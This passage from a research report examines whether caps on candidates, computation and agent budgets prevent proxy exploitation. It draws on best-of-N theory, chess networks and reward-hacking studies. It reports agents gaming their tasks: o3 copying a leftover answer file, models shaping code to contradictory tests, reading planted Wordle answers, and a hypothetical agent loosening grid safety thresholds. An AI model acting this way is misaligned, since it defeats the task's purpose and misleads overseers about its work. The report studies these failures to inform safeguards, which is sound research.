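Whether Q starts to fall at the top depends on how common very large errors are. Gui and colleagues first assume that true quality has upper and lower limits and that each score is the true quality plus an error unrelated to that quality.

| Distribution of errors | What happens to true quality as N grows |
|---|---|
| Gaussian, where very large errors are extremely rare | It keeps rising toward the best possible value |
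| Laplace, where they are somewhat less rare | It levels off above the average of a random draw |
| Heavy-tailed, such as Student's t, where they are fairly common | It eventually returns to the average of a random draw |

An extremely high score can come from a very good output or a very large error. If errors are Gaussian, each additional unit of error is much less likely than the one before, so high quality becomes the more likely explanation as scores rise. If errors are heavy-tailed, an enormous error is hardly less likely than a slightly smaller one. An extreme score is then almost no evidence of quality, and picking the output with the highest score is hardly better than picking one at random.

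The N at which the peak occurs depends largely on how heavy the tail is. Gui and colleagues work through a case with Student's t distributions, which have heavier tails at lower degrees of freedom, and outputs that are equally likely to be right or wrong. The best N is 5 with one degree of freedom, 11 with three, and between 22 and 24 with five. The size of the errors mainly affects how high the peak is.

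If the quality of the selected output falls back to the average of a random draw, the failure is mild, because the system wastes its effort but does no worse than its sampler. This depends on the errors being unrelated to quality. An exploit breaks that assumption, since it is a bad output with an unusually large error in its favor. Gui and colleagues show that if the errors vary most among the worst outputs, selection can end up returning those outputs, even when every error is Gaussian. The highest scores then go to the outputs with the most variable errors, and true quality has little influence on which output is selected.

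A defect can also hide beyond the range of a designer's tests. Suppose two proxies are identical except in the top share δ of their rankings. Gui and colleagues prove that the resulting difference in true quality is at most

(range of true quality) × (1 − (1 − δ)^N)

For a defect in the top 0.1%, this is about 1% of the range at N = 10, 10% at N = 100 and 63% at N = 1,000. The defect stays hidden until N is roughly 1/δ. A small cap therefore protects against defects that occupy a tiny share of the ranking, including undiscovered ones. For the same reason, a test with 100 candidates provides no assurance about what happens with 10,000, even if quality was improving steadily when the test ended.

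### Evidence from simulations and reward models

Gui and colleagues tested the theory in 162 simulated conditions, which combined three distributions of true quality, nine kinds of error and six levels of correlation between proxy and truth. Each condition used 20,000 sets of up to 512 candidates. Of the 54 conditions whose distribution of quality best fits the theory, 24 showed a clear decline, 20 improved all the way to 512, and 10 leveled off or were inconclusive. Declines occurred at all six levels of correlation, but only with the four heaviest-tailed kinds of error, which always produced them. Even a proxy that correlated 0.95 with true quality led to a decline if its largest errors were common enough.

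One heavy-tailed distribution, Student's t with 30 degrees of freedom, showed no decline within 512 candidates, although the theory implies that a decline must eventually occur. Another 12 simulations used Gaussian errors whose size depended on quality. When the errors were largest among the worst outputs, 4 of the 6 conditions showed clear declines, and in the condition with the largest decline, the system did worse than a random pick.

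Experiments with real reward models found fewer failures. An open language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, generated 256 answers to each of the 500 competition mathematics problems in MATH-500 and to each of 1,319 grade-school problems from GSM8K. Four reward models scored the answers. When given the questions along with the answers, none produced a statistically reliable decline on either set.

The clear failure came when the reward model Tulu-3 8B scored the MATH-500 answers without seeing the questions. The best N fell from 64 to 4, and by N = 256 the share of correct answers had dropped about 6 percentage points from its peak. The change of format, rather than the missing questions, may have caused much of the drop. When the researchers kept the usual chat format and put a placeholder where the question would be, the drop shrank to less than 1 point and was no longer statistically reliable.

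Gui and colleagues also examined public data with 32 answers per prompt, covering 13 reward models on five kinds of task. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the highest-scoring eighth of the answers were worse than average, and all 6 involved writing code. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at 2 candidates and was 5.9 percentage points lower at 32. For three others, accuracy was highest with 1 candidate, so any selection made it worse, and using 32 lowered it by between 7.6 and 17.1 points.

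These failures were rare and confined to code, which suggests that a tight cap would usually reduce accuracy without any benefit. But the public data stop at 32 candidates, where a defect in the top 0.1% could change accuracy by at most about 3 points, so they provide little evidence about systems that draw thousands. The data also measure wrong answers, and a model that ranks answers well by correctness can still badly misjudge a seriously harmful output.

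### Choosing N or changing the rule

A designer who has both proxy scores and reliable true scores for some outputs can estimate the best N directly. True scores are easiest to get for tasks with checkable answers. Khalaf and colleagues built a procedure called HedgeTune to make this estimate. Gui and colleagues used a simpler approach on the public data. They split each data set in half, checked whether the top-scoring answers in one half were worse than average, lowered the cap if they were, and tested the resulting cap on the other half. Compared with always using 32 candidates, this raised accuracy by 0.85 percentage points across all 65 combinations and by 9.2 points on the 6 bad ones.

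Examining the top of a reward model's ranking was only slightly better at predicting where a cap would help than an ordinary measure of how often the model ranks a right answer above a wrong one. But examining the top also indicates which values of N are at risk.

Changing the selection rule can remove the need for a small N. Soft best-of-N draws N candidates and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λ × score), so a larger λ favors high scores more strongly. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that as N grows, the results approach a fixed distribution, with the remaining gap shrinking in proportion to 1/N. With scores between 0 and 1 and λ set to 2, no output can become more than e², or about 7.4, times as likely as in a single draw, however many candidates the system draws. N then mainly affects compute use and how closely the results match the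 fixed distribution, while λ determines how mild the system is.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) found that soft selection can do better than best-of-N when the proxy is vulnerable to overoptimization. On Gui and colleagues' public data, a rank-based version of soft selection raised accuracy on the 6 bad combinations by 9.2 points, as much as the lower caps did.

Khalaf and colleagues propose another rule, Best-of-Poisson, which chooses the number of candidates at random before each use and then returns the highest-scoring one. It comes very close to the best possible tradeoff between proxy score and KL divergence. It limits the average number of candidates, but will occasionally draw many more than that.

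Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how well any selection rule can do when the proxy is imperfect. They measure the proxy's error as its average squared error over the model's ordinary outputs. The N-fold ceiling applies to this average too. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the proxy's typical error is 0.1, its average squared error is 0.01. Selecting among 100 candidates could raise that to 1, which would make the winner's score worthless.

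No selection rule can fully escape the problem. Huang and colleagues prove that for every rule there is a case in which it falls short of a better policy by at least

¼ × √(C × average squared error)

C measures how rarely the model produces what the better policy would. If the better policy always gives an answer that the model gives once in 100 draws, C is 100. With an average squared error of 0.01, the shortfall is at least 0.25. This limit comes from the sampler and the proxy, so a smaller cap or more computation does not remove it.

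Best-of-N can match the best achievable result if the designer chooses N well and the model produces every good answer often enough. Under weaker conditions it falls short, and past a critical N its results get worse. Huang and colleagues therefore designed InferenceTimePessimism, which limits how far selection can move from the model by penalizing large increases in an output's probability. On GSM8K, best-of-N first improved accuracy and then reduced it as N grew, while accuracy under InferenceTimePessimism did not decline. Beyond a point set by the penalty, InferenceTimePessimism stopped raising the proxy score. Like soft selection, it is mild because it limits departure from the model, and it can use as many candidates as the designer can generate.

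### Using several judges

A designer can also try to make the proxy's errors smaller by averaging the scores of several judges, such as reward models or language models asked to grade answers. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove bounds on how much selection can exploit such a group. Apart from any bias that affects all answers to a prompt equally, the winner's average score overstates its true quality by an expected amount of at most

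√(2 × v × log N)

Here v describes the spread of the averaged error. With a typical error of 0.1, v is 0.01, and the bound is 0.30 for 100 candidates and 0.43 for 10,000. The expected loss in true quality, compared with the best candidate in the sample, is at most twice the bound.

These bounds grow slowly because they assume that large errors are at least as rare as under a Gaussian distribution. Heavy-tailed errors violate that assumption. If a system uses earlier scores to choose its next candidate, the assumption must also hold at each step, given everything the system has seen so far.

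Averaging helps only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. If four judges' errors are uncorrelated and equally variable, averaging reduces the error variance to 25% of one judge's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 62.5%, and adding more judges with the same correlation cannot bring it below 50%. When Afrin and Shihab measured groups of four real judges, each group was worth about one and a half independent judges.

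Disagreement among judges does not reveal the errors they share. If every judge overrates confident answers by the same amount, they will agree about those answers, and their scores will look the same as if confident answers really were better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no one can distinguish these cases from the scores alone. Doing so requires outside evidence of quality or further assumptions about the errors.

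In a test on 120 GSM8K problems with 32 candidates each, averaging the scores of five judges instead of using one judge raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points and substantially reduced overstatement. The small model that wrote the candidates solved only about 3% of the problems per attempt, so the result may not carry over to stronger systems. Afrin and Shihab also tried to use data to certify a limit on the exploitable error, without assuming that the errors were nearly Gaussian. The certificate was valid but uninformative, because its limits were as wide as the scoring scale. They had 80 pairs of candidates and estimated that a useful certificate would require about 100,000.

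## Limits on computation at run time

The effect of a cap on run-time computation depends on training even more than the effect of a cap on candidates does. If developers have already done the search, a system under a tight cap can use the results without searching at all.

### How training stores the results of a search

In amortized search, the search happens during training and the model later reproduces the results. The term comes from accounting, where a firm amortizes a large one-time cost by spreading it over years of use.

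AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, works this way. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each legal move (the policy) and a prediction of the game's result (the value). Before each move of a training game, the program runs a tree search, which follows promising sequences of moves and uses the network to evaluate the positions they lead to. The search usually finds a better move than the policy alone would. Training then adjusts the policy to match how often the search visited each move, and the value to match the game's result. The improved network makes the next searches better, and the cycle repeats.

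After enough cycles, the policy's top move is often the one the search would have chosen. A user can then switch the search off and play that move after running the position through the network once.

Training a system can take far more computation than using it to make one decision. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) trained a chess network on 500 million games of about 200 positions each. The program that played those games searched 600 positions per move, or roughly 60 trillion positions in total. The trained network can choose a move after evaluating a single position.

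### What the cap costs in chess

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of a search a network can store. The researchers had Stockfish 16, a leading search-based engine, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million human chess games. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each of 15.3 billion estimates, which would take a single copy about 24 years. The researchers then trained networks of up to 270 million parameters to predict these estimates.

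The largest network plays by scoring every legal move and choosing the highest. It does not search through later moves, yet it reached an Elo rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. (A player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent is expected to score about 76%, and one rated 400 points above about 91%.) Memorization cannot explain this, because the network solved 95.4% of 10,000 test puzzles although only 1.33% of their starting positions were in its training data.

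Its rating against other programs on Lichess was much lower, at 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the gap: people resign lost positions that a program would play on, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and programs exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more than people do. The network also had a little help from search. When it rated all five of its best moves at least 99% likely to win and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this, the researchers played Stockfish's choice.

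They also held a tournament among engines with and without search. In the table, a simulation is one step of tree search, so 400 simulations take about 400 times as much computation as a single pass.

| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network alone | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy network alone | 2292 | 88.6% |
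| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| 270-million-parameter network, no search | 2299 | 95.4% |

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's method. Without search it lost 566 Elo points, which reduces its expected score against the full version to about 4%. Capping run-time computation therefore makes a system much weaker. But Leela's policy network still performed as well as the network that plays people at grandmaster strength, so switching off the search would not give a game designer an opponent that ordinary players could beat.

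Leela's networks have since improved. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024), the policy of its BT4 network was 270 points stronger than that of its best older-type network, and BT4 used less computation. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested BT4 without search on puzzles in which one side can force checkmate.

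| Moves needed to force checkmate | Puzzles BT4 solved without search |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% |
| 2 | 97.0% |
| 3 | 89.0% |
| 4 | 77.6% |
| 5 | 70.7% |

BT4 also won all five games against a player rated above 2100, again using one pass per move. Its accuracy falls as the forced win gets longer, so the one-pass limit weakens its play most where the right move depends on exact calculation. It can also miss very simple wins. In one position that Lin and colleagues studied, BT4 gave a probability of 28.8% to a move that delivers checkmate immediately and 35.8% to a pawn capture. A program that tried every legal move would have found the checkmate.

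A less thoroughly trained network loses far more strength without search, falling well below the grandmaster level that the better-trained network keeps. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a project with limited computation for training, and reports a rating of 1,658 for the policy alone and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, which take less than five seconds on a consumer graphics card. Part of the 1,593-point gap reflects the deeper search, but the returns diminish, and the last tenfold increase in searching added only 137 points.

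### The exchange rate between training and run time

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much run-time computation extra training can replace. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models of different sizes to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombic board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. He saved snapshots of the models during training. On a 9×9 board, he then let the snapshots search trees of 1 to 512 positions per move and compared their playing strength.

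For the same strength, each tenfold increase in training computation eliminated about 15-fold of the run-time computation. Since 15 is about 10^1.18, this amounts to

run-time computation needed ∝ (training computation)^(−1.18)

Doubling the training reduces the search needed by a factor of about 2.3. At this rate, about 200 times as much training would reduce the search needed from 512 positions to one, the minimum.

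Jones had expected to need much less computation at run time than in training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. He explains that a search at run time has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve the network's play in all the positions it might meet. But developers train a model once and benefit every time they use it. The more often they expect to use it, the more reason they have to move the search into training, where a run-time cap does not apply.

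Jones also found that an agent with twice its opponent's computation won about two-thirds of the time. The win rate is the same in a toy game where each player draws one random number per unit of computation and the highest number wins. This suggests a link to best-of-N, though Jones allows that the match may be a coincidence. If it is not, training resembles drawing candidates in advance and keeping the best, and a cap on candidates at run time would not limit those draws either.

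The figure of 15 comes from one game on small boards, so it may not hold elsewhere. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that Connect Four and Pentago show a similar relationship between training computation and strength, but that relationship does not give the exchange rate.

Developers have also begun to design for a run-time cap by training networks specifically to play without search. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) argues that imitating a search is poor preparation for playing without one. It instead trains a strong Leela network through self-play without search, rewarding the network for its results. Plain self-play improved the network's handling of short forced checkmates but severely weakened its handling of long ones. On five-move checkmates, its performance fell to 0.07 times the starting level. A version that kept the network's exploration close to its original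 move probabilities improved on checkmates of every length.

### Language models that answer directly

Language models do much of their run-time computation by writing out reasoning before they answer, so limiting the length of that reasoning is a natural way to cap computation. This doesn't limit what the model computes within each forward pass. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) notes that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older OpenAI model, played chess at a rating of about 1700 by outputting its next move directly.

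Their own experiments started from Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct, a small open model. They first trained it on examples that gave the best move immediately, without explanation, to force knowledge of chess into its internal layers. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, and let the model reason in writing. It played well, but its written reasoning was often inconsistent with the move it chose. The reasoning evidently did not determine those moves, so limiting its length would have restricted the text more than the choice of move. When they trained the model on sequences of best moves instead, it scored similarly and its reasoning matched its moves.

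A model can also store knowledge that a person would have to look up. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. Without internet access, the two best agents each solved 46. Many of the problems depend on formulas from specialized papers, and the researchers did not supply these formulas. They conclude that the models have memorized large parts of the physics literature.

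### Why a fixed cap loosens

With internet access, the best agent in *TheoPhysEval* solved 49 of the 50 problems for under $3 each. A spending cap of $3 per task therefore now covers calculations that would take an expert up to a day. These are routine research calculations that use known methods and don't require much originality.

The costs also show that a cap can track capability poorly. The table gives totals across all 50 problems when the models had internet access. Tokens are the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and the costs use the developers' standard prices.

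| Model | Problems solved | Tokens read and written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 37 million | $116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 211 million | $240 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 607 million | $95 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 1,026 million | $37 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 972 million | $312 |

The most capable agent used the fewest tokens, averaging about 750,000 per problem, while the others averaged between 4 million and 21 million. A cap of one million tokens per problem would therefore have restricted every agent except the strongest. Tokens are an imperfect measure of computation, since a larger model does more work for each one. But a cap of $3 per problem would do no better, because it would restrict the agents in second and last place but not the other three. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once per condition, so small differences in the number of problems solved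 mean little, but the differences in tokens are far larger.

Chess gives a cleaner measurement because the newer and older networks do the same task. Ruoss and colleagues' network uses about 427 billion arithmetic operations per move. Later in 2024, Monroe and Chalmers matched its puzzle accuracy and slightly exceeded its rating with 12.8 billion. Most of the reduction came from taking a move directly from the policy instead of scoring about 20 legal moves one by one. The rest came from a network design better suited to the chessboard's geometry. A cap of 13 billion operations per move would have excluded all three networks in the earlier study, even the smallest, which had a rating of 2007, but would allow the newer network, rated 2347.

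*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a further redesign that added more than 100 points to Leela's strength with search.

Efficiency gains of this kind can bring an exploit under a cap that once excluded it. Suppose a task takes 10 units of computation, an exploit takes 300, and the designer sets the cap at 100. If better methods then reduce the computation needed for everything by a factor of 30, the exploit takes 10 units, well under the cap.

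The designer could lower the cap to 5, which would exclude the exploit and still allow the task, which now takes a third of a unit. This works only if someone notices that both now need less computation, and only if the two amounts fell by a similar factor. The cap also cannot go below a single pass, because a network has to run at least once to do anything. If a single pass is enough to produce the exploit, no cap on computation can exclude it and leave a working system.

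### Whether networks search internally

The discussion so far has treated a single pass as involving no search. But a network might search within that pass, comparing possible actions across its layers before it gives an output.

One argument for expecting this is that a program that contains an objective and searches for good actions can be much shorter than one that lists the right response to every situation. If training favors simple programs, it should favor those that search.

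*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, an essay on an online forum, objects that this argument confuses short programs with programs that use little computation. Human programmers tend to write short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's, and the shortest solution to a problem is often a wasteful search. Gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, instead adjusts the parameters of a computation whose size is fixed in advance. Any computation the network uses to evaluate bad candidates is unavailable for running a better set of rules, so training may well produce a collection of heuristics rather than a search.

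Suppose the right program is 1,000 bits long and a 50-bit test can recognize it. A search program that tries every possibility until one passes the test can be little more than 50 bits long, but it may have to try 2^1,000 candidates, so any realistic limit on computation rules it out. The same limit does not rule out a cleverer search that tries a few dozen good candidates.

Critics of the essay, including the alignment researcher John Wentworth, made a similar point. Wentworth replied that search means general problem-solving, and that efficient methods rarely enumerate actions. People solve hard problems by working on subproblems and analogies. The essay's author preferred to reserve "search" for methods that evaluate many candidates, but accepted that training might still produce such search in domains with few regularities, such as randomized mazes.

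Chess networks provide direct evidence. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues examined a Leela network on puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, summarize three tests from that work:

- Jenner's team replaced the network's internal activity for one square at a time with activity from a slightly altered position. The squares where later moves of the winning sequence would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of its first move.
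- Blocking a single connection, which carried information from the destination of the player's second move back to that of the first, made the network much less likely to choose correctly.
- A simple model that read only the network's internal activity could predict the player's second move.

Lin and colleagues found look-ahead in BT4 as well. They identified the 100 internal features with the greatest influence on each of its two most likely moves. The two sets overlapped by only about 7%, which suggests that the network evaluates candidate moves side by side.

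These results count against the claim that trained networks never look ahead. They show a network following a winning sequence for a few moves and considering several alternatives, which is much less than a tree search over thousands of positions. Chess networks are also a favorable place to find look-ahead, since they are trained to imitate a search. Any inner search must fit within the network's layers, so a limit on run-time computation does count it. The limit still doesn't count the search that happened during training, which is the larger omission.

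Look-ahead does not always determine what the network does. Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 puzzles that the network had solved in its middle layers before its later layers changed the answer. The look-ahead still worked in these positions. In 68% of them the network replaced the winning move, usually a sacrifice, with a quiet one. When the researchers counteracted the later layers' bias toward safe play, the network solved 72% of the puzzles.

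The same study read out the network's preferred move after each of its 15 layers, which works like a cap on computation within a single pass. The network's rating was 993 after six layers, 1082 after eleven, 1670 after fourteen and 2268 after all fifteen. Stopping early made the network much weaker, but it also skipped the layers that favored cautious moves. This is caution only in the chess sense, but the result is a counterexample to the idea that a system that computes less will behave more conservatively.

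A network cut off after a fixed number of layers can also perform much worse than one trained with only that many. The network that Sandmann and colleagues studied had a rating of 1028 after eight layers. Monroe and Chalmers trained a much smaller network with only eight layers, and it reached 2105. Both ratings are tied to the scale used by Ruoss and colleagues. An engineer who tests a cap by interrupting an existing model could greatly underestimate what a model trained for that cap can do.

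### Exact objectives and flawed proxies

The rules of chess define winning exactly, and the researchers could check the answers to the physics problems. In both cases a better score means better performance, so the results measure how much competence a system keeps under a cap. They do not show how readily it would exploit a flawed proxy, or whether an exploit would need more or less computation than the task itself.

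One small flaw in the chess data does resemble a proxy failure. Ruoss and colleagues labeled every position where Stockfish saw a forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, whether the checkmate was 3 moves away or 30. In a winning position, the network could therefore rate several moves equally. It sometimes switched between winning plans without completing any, which risked a draw. Consulting Stockfish solved the problem because more search brought play closer to the real goal, whereas more search with a proxy that is wrong at its highest scores would lead away from that goal.

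A cap can still prevent some exploits. BT4's results on long checkmates suggest that a single pass is least reliable when success depends on an exact sequence specific to the position. If exploits also depend on such sequences, a system that has to work them out afresh will often fail under a tight cap.

An exploit that works in many situations is easier to store. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, so if a system comes across such an exploit often enough during training, its model can learn it the way it learns a common checkmate. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* expresses doubt that AlphaZero's policy network searches, but suggests it might fail in similar ways to a search because it was trained to imitate one. If the coding agent in Marklund and colleagues' power-grid example had learned in training to loosen the safety thresholds, it could do so in its first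 edit, using no more computation than an honest repair of the same length.

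## Tight budgets and shortcuts in language-model agents

A cap on computation can exclude an exploit only if the exploit needs more computation than the cap allows. Language-model agents are a good place to test this because their steps are easy to count. In such an agent, a language model repeatedly calls a tool, such as one that runs code or opens a file, reads the result and decides what to do next. Developers can limit the agent's tool calls, attempts, running time or amount of reasoning. They also have to watch for reward hacking, which means scoring well on a proxy in a way that defeats the task's purpose.

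Some experiments find that tighter limits reduce reward hacking, and others find that they increase it. The result often depends on whether solving the task as intended or taking the shortcut uses less of the budget.

### Two costs and one budget

Let h be the resources needed to do a task honestly, e the resources needed for a shortcut that earns the same score, and B the budget, all in the same unit.

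| Budget | What the agent can finish |
|---|---|
| B is smaller than both h and e | Neither |
| B is at least e but smaller than h | Only the shortcut |
| B is at least h but smaller than e | Only the honest work |
| B is at least as large as both | Either one |

A safe budget B allows the task but not the shortcut. If honest work needs h and the shortcut needs e, this means h ≤ B < e, so a safe budget exists only if honest work needs less than the shortcut. If the shortcut needs less, tightening the budget rules out the honest work first. When both fit, the outcome depends on the agent's disposition, meaning how readily it takes a shortcut when it has a choice.

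*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes an agent running o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, that had to search a 50-megabyte log for records meeting certain conditions. The search takes about eight tool calls, but the agent instead used two calls to find a leftover file of answers in its workspace and copy them. When Thaman removed the file, the same agent solved the task honestly, so the 15-minute time limit had left enough time for the honest solution.

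A limit on tool calls could not have corrected this, because searching the log took eight calls and copying the answers took only two. Any limit that allowed the search would also have allowed the copying. A limit of 5 would have blocked only the search, and a limit of 1 would have blocked both.

An agent can also start with enough calls for either the honest route or the shortcut and later have enough only for the shortcut. Suppose the limit is 10 calls, the honest route takes 8 and the shortcut takes 2. If the agent spends 4 calls on a method that fails, the remaining 6 are too few to start again honestly but enough for the shortcut. The agent can still stop and report that it has not finished instead of cheating. Whether it does depends on its disposition and on whether its instructions make stopping acceptable.

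### When honest work gets harder

Thaman tested 13 models on four kinds of work: processing data, investigating logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing damaged data sets. The agents could read files used in grading, as they can in many real evaluations. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

When the budget allows both the intended solution and a shortcut, a model's disposition strongly affects which one it takes. DeepSeek-V3 exploited the tasks in only 0.6% of runs, although it has the same design and initial training as R1-Zero and faced the same tasks under the same limits. The two models differ in their later training, which was reinforcement learning for R1-Zero and relied mainly on examples of good answers for V3.

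Each task also had a harder variant, which offered the same shortcuts but took more work to complete honestly. The median number of tool calls in successful honest runs rose from 12 to 23. All 13 models took shortcuts more often on the harder variants, including the two that had never done so on the standard tasks.

| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder variants |
|---|---|---|
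| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be statistically reliable on their own, but chance is very unlikely to explain an increase in all 13 models. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates themselves may not describe current systems.

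These results fit the idea that agents turn to shortcuts as h grows and e stays the same, but they do not isolate the effect of a budget. Thaman's harder variants combined tighter time and memory limits, which lower B, with larger data sets, misleading files and additional hidden checks, which raise h. Either change would make it harder to finish the task honestly within the budget.

Thaman also linked tasks into chains of up to seven steps, in which each step used the results of the one before. Exploit rates were low for chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five, and then leveled off or fell slightly. Length alone doesn't explain this pattern, since the rates should then have kept rising. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth step, the first that the grader checks against data the agent cannot see. The agent can test its own work on the earlier steps, but from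 the fifth on it has to submit without knowing whether it has succeeded.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test of a budget in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. They gave agents text-based games and a set of simulated files, and planted shortcuts in the files so that a program could detect when an agent used one. In Wordle, where the player has to identify a secret five-letter word from feedback on each guess, they cut the number of guesses allowed in stages from 6 to 2 and changed nothing else. Most of the five models they tested hacked more often as the number of guesses fell.

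The budget in this experiment limited only honest play, because looking through the files did not count as a turn and an agent that had found the answer needed just one guess. An agent without the answer seldom gets the word in two guesses. Cutting the budget therefore made honest success unlikely but left the shortcut as easy as before.

In two other games, the researchers instead made the honest work longer. They increased the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, from 3 to 7, which raises the shortest legal solution from 7 moves to 127. They also shuffled a sliding-tile puzzle more thoroughly. Most language models again hacked more as difficulty rose, so a smaller B and a larger h had similar effects, as the model predicts.

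Each combination of model, game and difficulty had only 10 runs, so the exact rates are uncertain. Roth and colleagues counted any reading of a planted answer file as a hack, though the standard instructions did not forbid opening it, and some agents may have done so out of curiosity. But in the published reasoning, several agents described the flaw they had found and said they would exploit it.

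### Extra attempts and permission to stop

A limit on attempts works differently from a limit on steps, because each failed attempt gives the agent information. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) studied this in *ImpossibleBench*, using programming tasks that no agent can complete honestly. They took tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs, and altered the automatic tests to contradict the written instructions. They told the agents to follow the instructions, so any agent that passed the tests must have cheated. In terms of the model, h is infinite, and the honest response is to stop or accept failing the tests.

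Allowing up to 10 submissions, with feedback on which tests had failed, raised the average cheating rate across models from 33% to 38%. It also raised the success rate on the original, solvable tasks from 80% to 83%. Limiting agents to one submission would therefore reduce both cheating and success. Because the extra submissions came with feedback, the experiment cannot separate the effect of more attempts from the effect of what the agents learned between them.

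When an agent's honest solution keeps failing the tests, the failures are evidence that honest attempts will not pass, and its next attempt is more likely to be a shortcut. The N-fold ceiling on best-of-N does not apply here because each attempt depends on the results of earlier ones.

When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and flag a task for a person to examine, GPT-5's cheating rate dropped from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. These drops were far larger than the average reduction from removing the extra submissions. Claude Opus 4.1's cheating rate changed much less. The agents' performance on the original tasks fell only slightly.

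Instructions can also make stopping acceptable. On a separate set of impossible programming puzzles, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions but 1% of the time when Zhong and colleagues told it to stop if the tests were wrong and not to shape its code around them. On the more realistic SWE-bench tasks, strict instructions reduced the rate only from 66% to 54%.

Agents cheated more on easier tasks in these experiments, which seems to contradict Thaman's results. The model can account for both, because Thaman made honest work harder and kept the shortcuts fixed. In *ImpossibleBench*, honest success is impossible at every level of difficulty, so only the effort needed to cheat, e, varies. Zhong and colleagues suggest that on a difficult task an agent has to spend longer understanding the code even to cheat. If so, harder tasks have a larger e, and fewer agents reach the point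 of cheating.

### Shortcuts that take time to find

The strongest case for limits comes from shortcuts that agents do not find immediately. Roth and colleagues had agents play ten games of Wordle in a row with full memory of the earlier games. Three of the five models hacked in this setting, and their first hack often came after several games. A limit of one or two games per run would have prevented many of these hacks.

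Once a model had hacked, it almost always did so again in later games. The cost of a shortcut has two parts, finding it and using it, and an agent with a memory pays to find it only once. Suppose finding a shortcut takes 20 steps, using it takes 1, and playing a game honestly takes 5. The total costs over n games are

shortcut: 20 + n

honest play: 5n

For a single game, the shortcut takes 21 steps and honest play takes 5, so a limit of 10 steps rules out the shortcut. The two take the same number of steps at five games, and by ten games the shortcut takes 30 while honest play takes 50, so any budget large enough for honest play also allows the shortcut.

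A limit of 10 steps per game does not stop an agent that keeps its memory between games from finding a shortcut that takes 20 steps of exploration. The agent can spend 5 steps of each game playing and 5 exploring, so after four games it can use the shortcut from then on. The designer would also have to clear the agent's memory between games, which would erase whatever it had legitimately learned.

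Roth and colleagues tested how the difficulty of finding a shortcut affects hacking by hiding the Wordle answer in progressively harder places. At the easiest level, the instructions gave the answer's location. At the hardest, the answer was in an encoded file buried among many others. Hacking declined steadily as the answer became harder to find. Two of the models always hacked when they knew the location but never at any harder level, so even a modest search was enough to stop them.

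Coding agents show a similar pattern over longer runs. In *SpecBench* (2026), agents improved programs step by step against an automatic score, and the gap between that score and the real quality of their work widened as the step budget increased. In one of its two task sets, where agents had to speed up specialized low-level code, 70% to 84% of runs included reward hacking. Stopping sooner would have left a smaller gap, but it would not have removed the problem on tasks like these.

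### Reasoning effort

Developers often let users set a model's reasoning effort. This limits computation less strictly than a cap, since the model still determines when to stop, but it changes how much computation an agent uses.

Higher effort can make an agent bolder. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents four hours on each of ten research projects to improve the code that trains an AI model. An agent could make safe adjustments, such as training for longer or changing a numerical setting, or it could change how the model learns. Agents changed the learning method in 8% of submissions at the lowest effort setting and 64% at the highest. The task asked for such changes, so the result concerns boldness rather than reward hacking.

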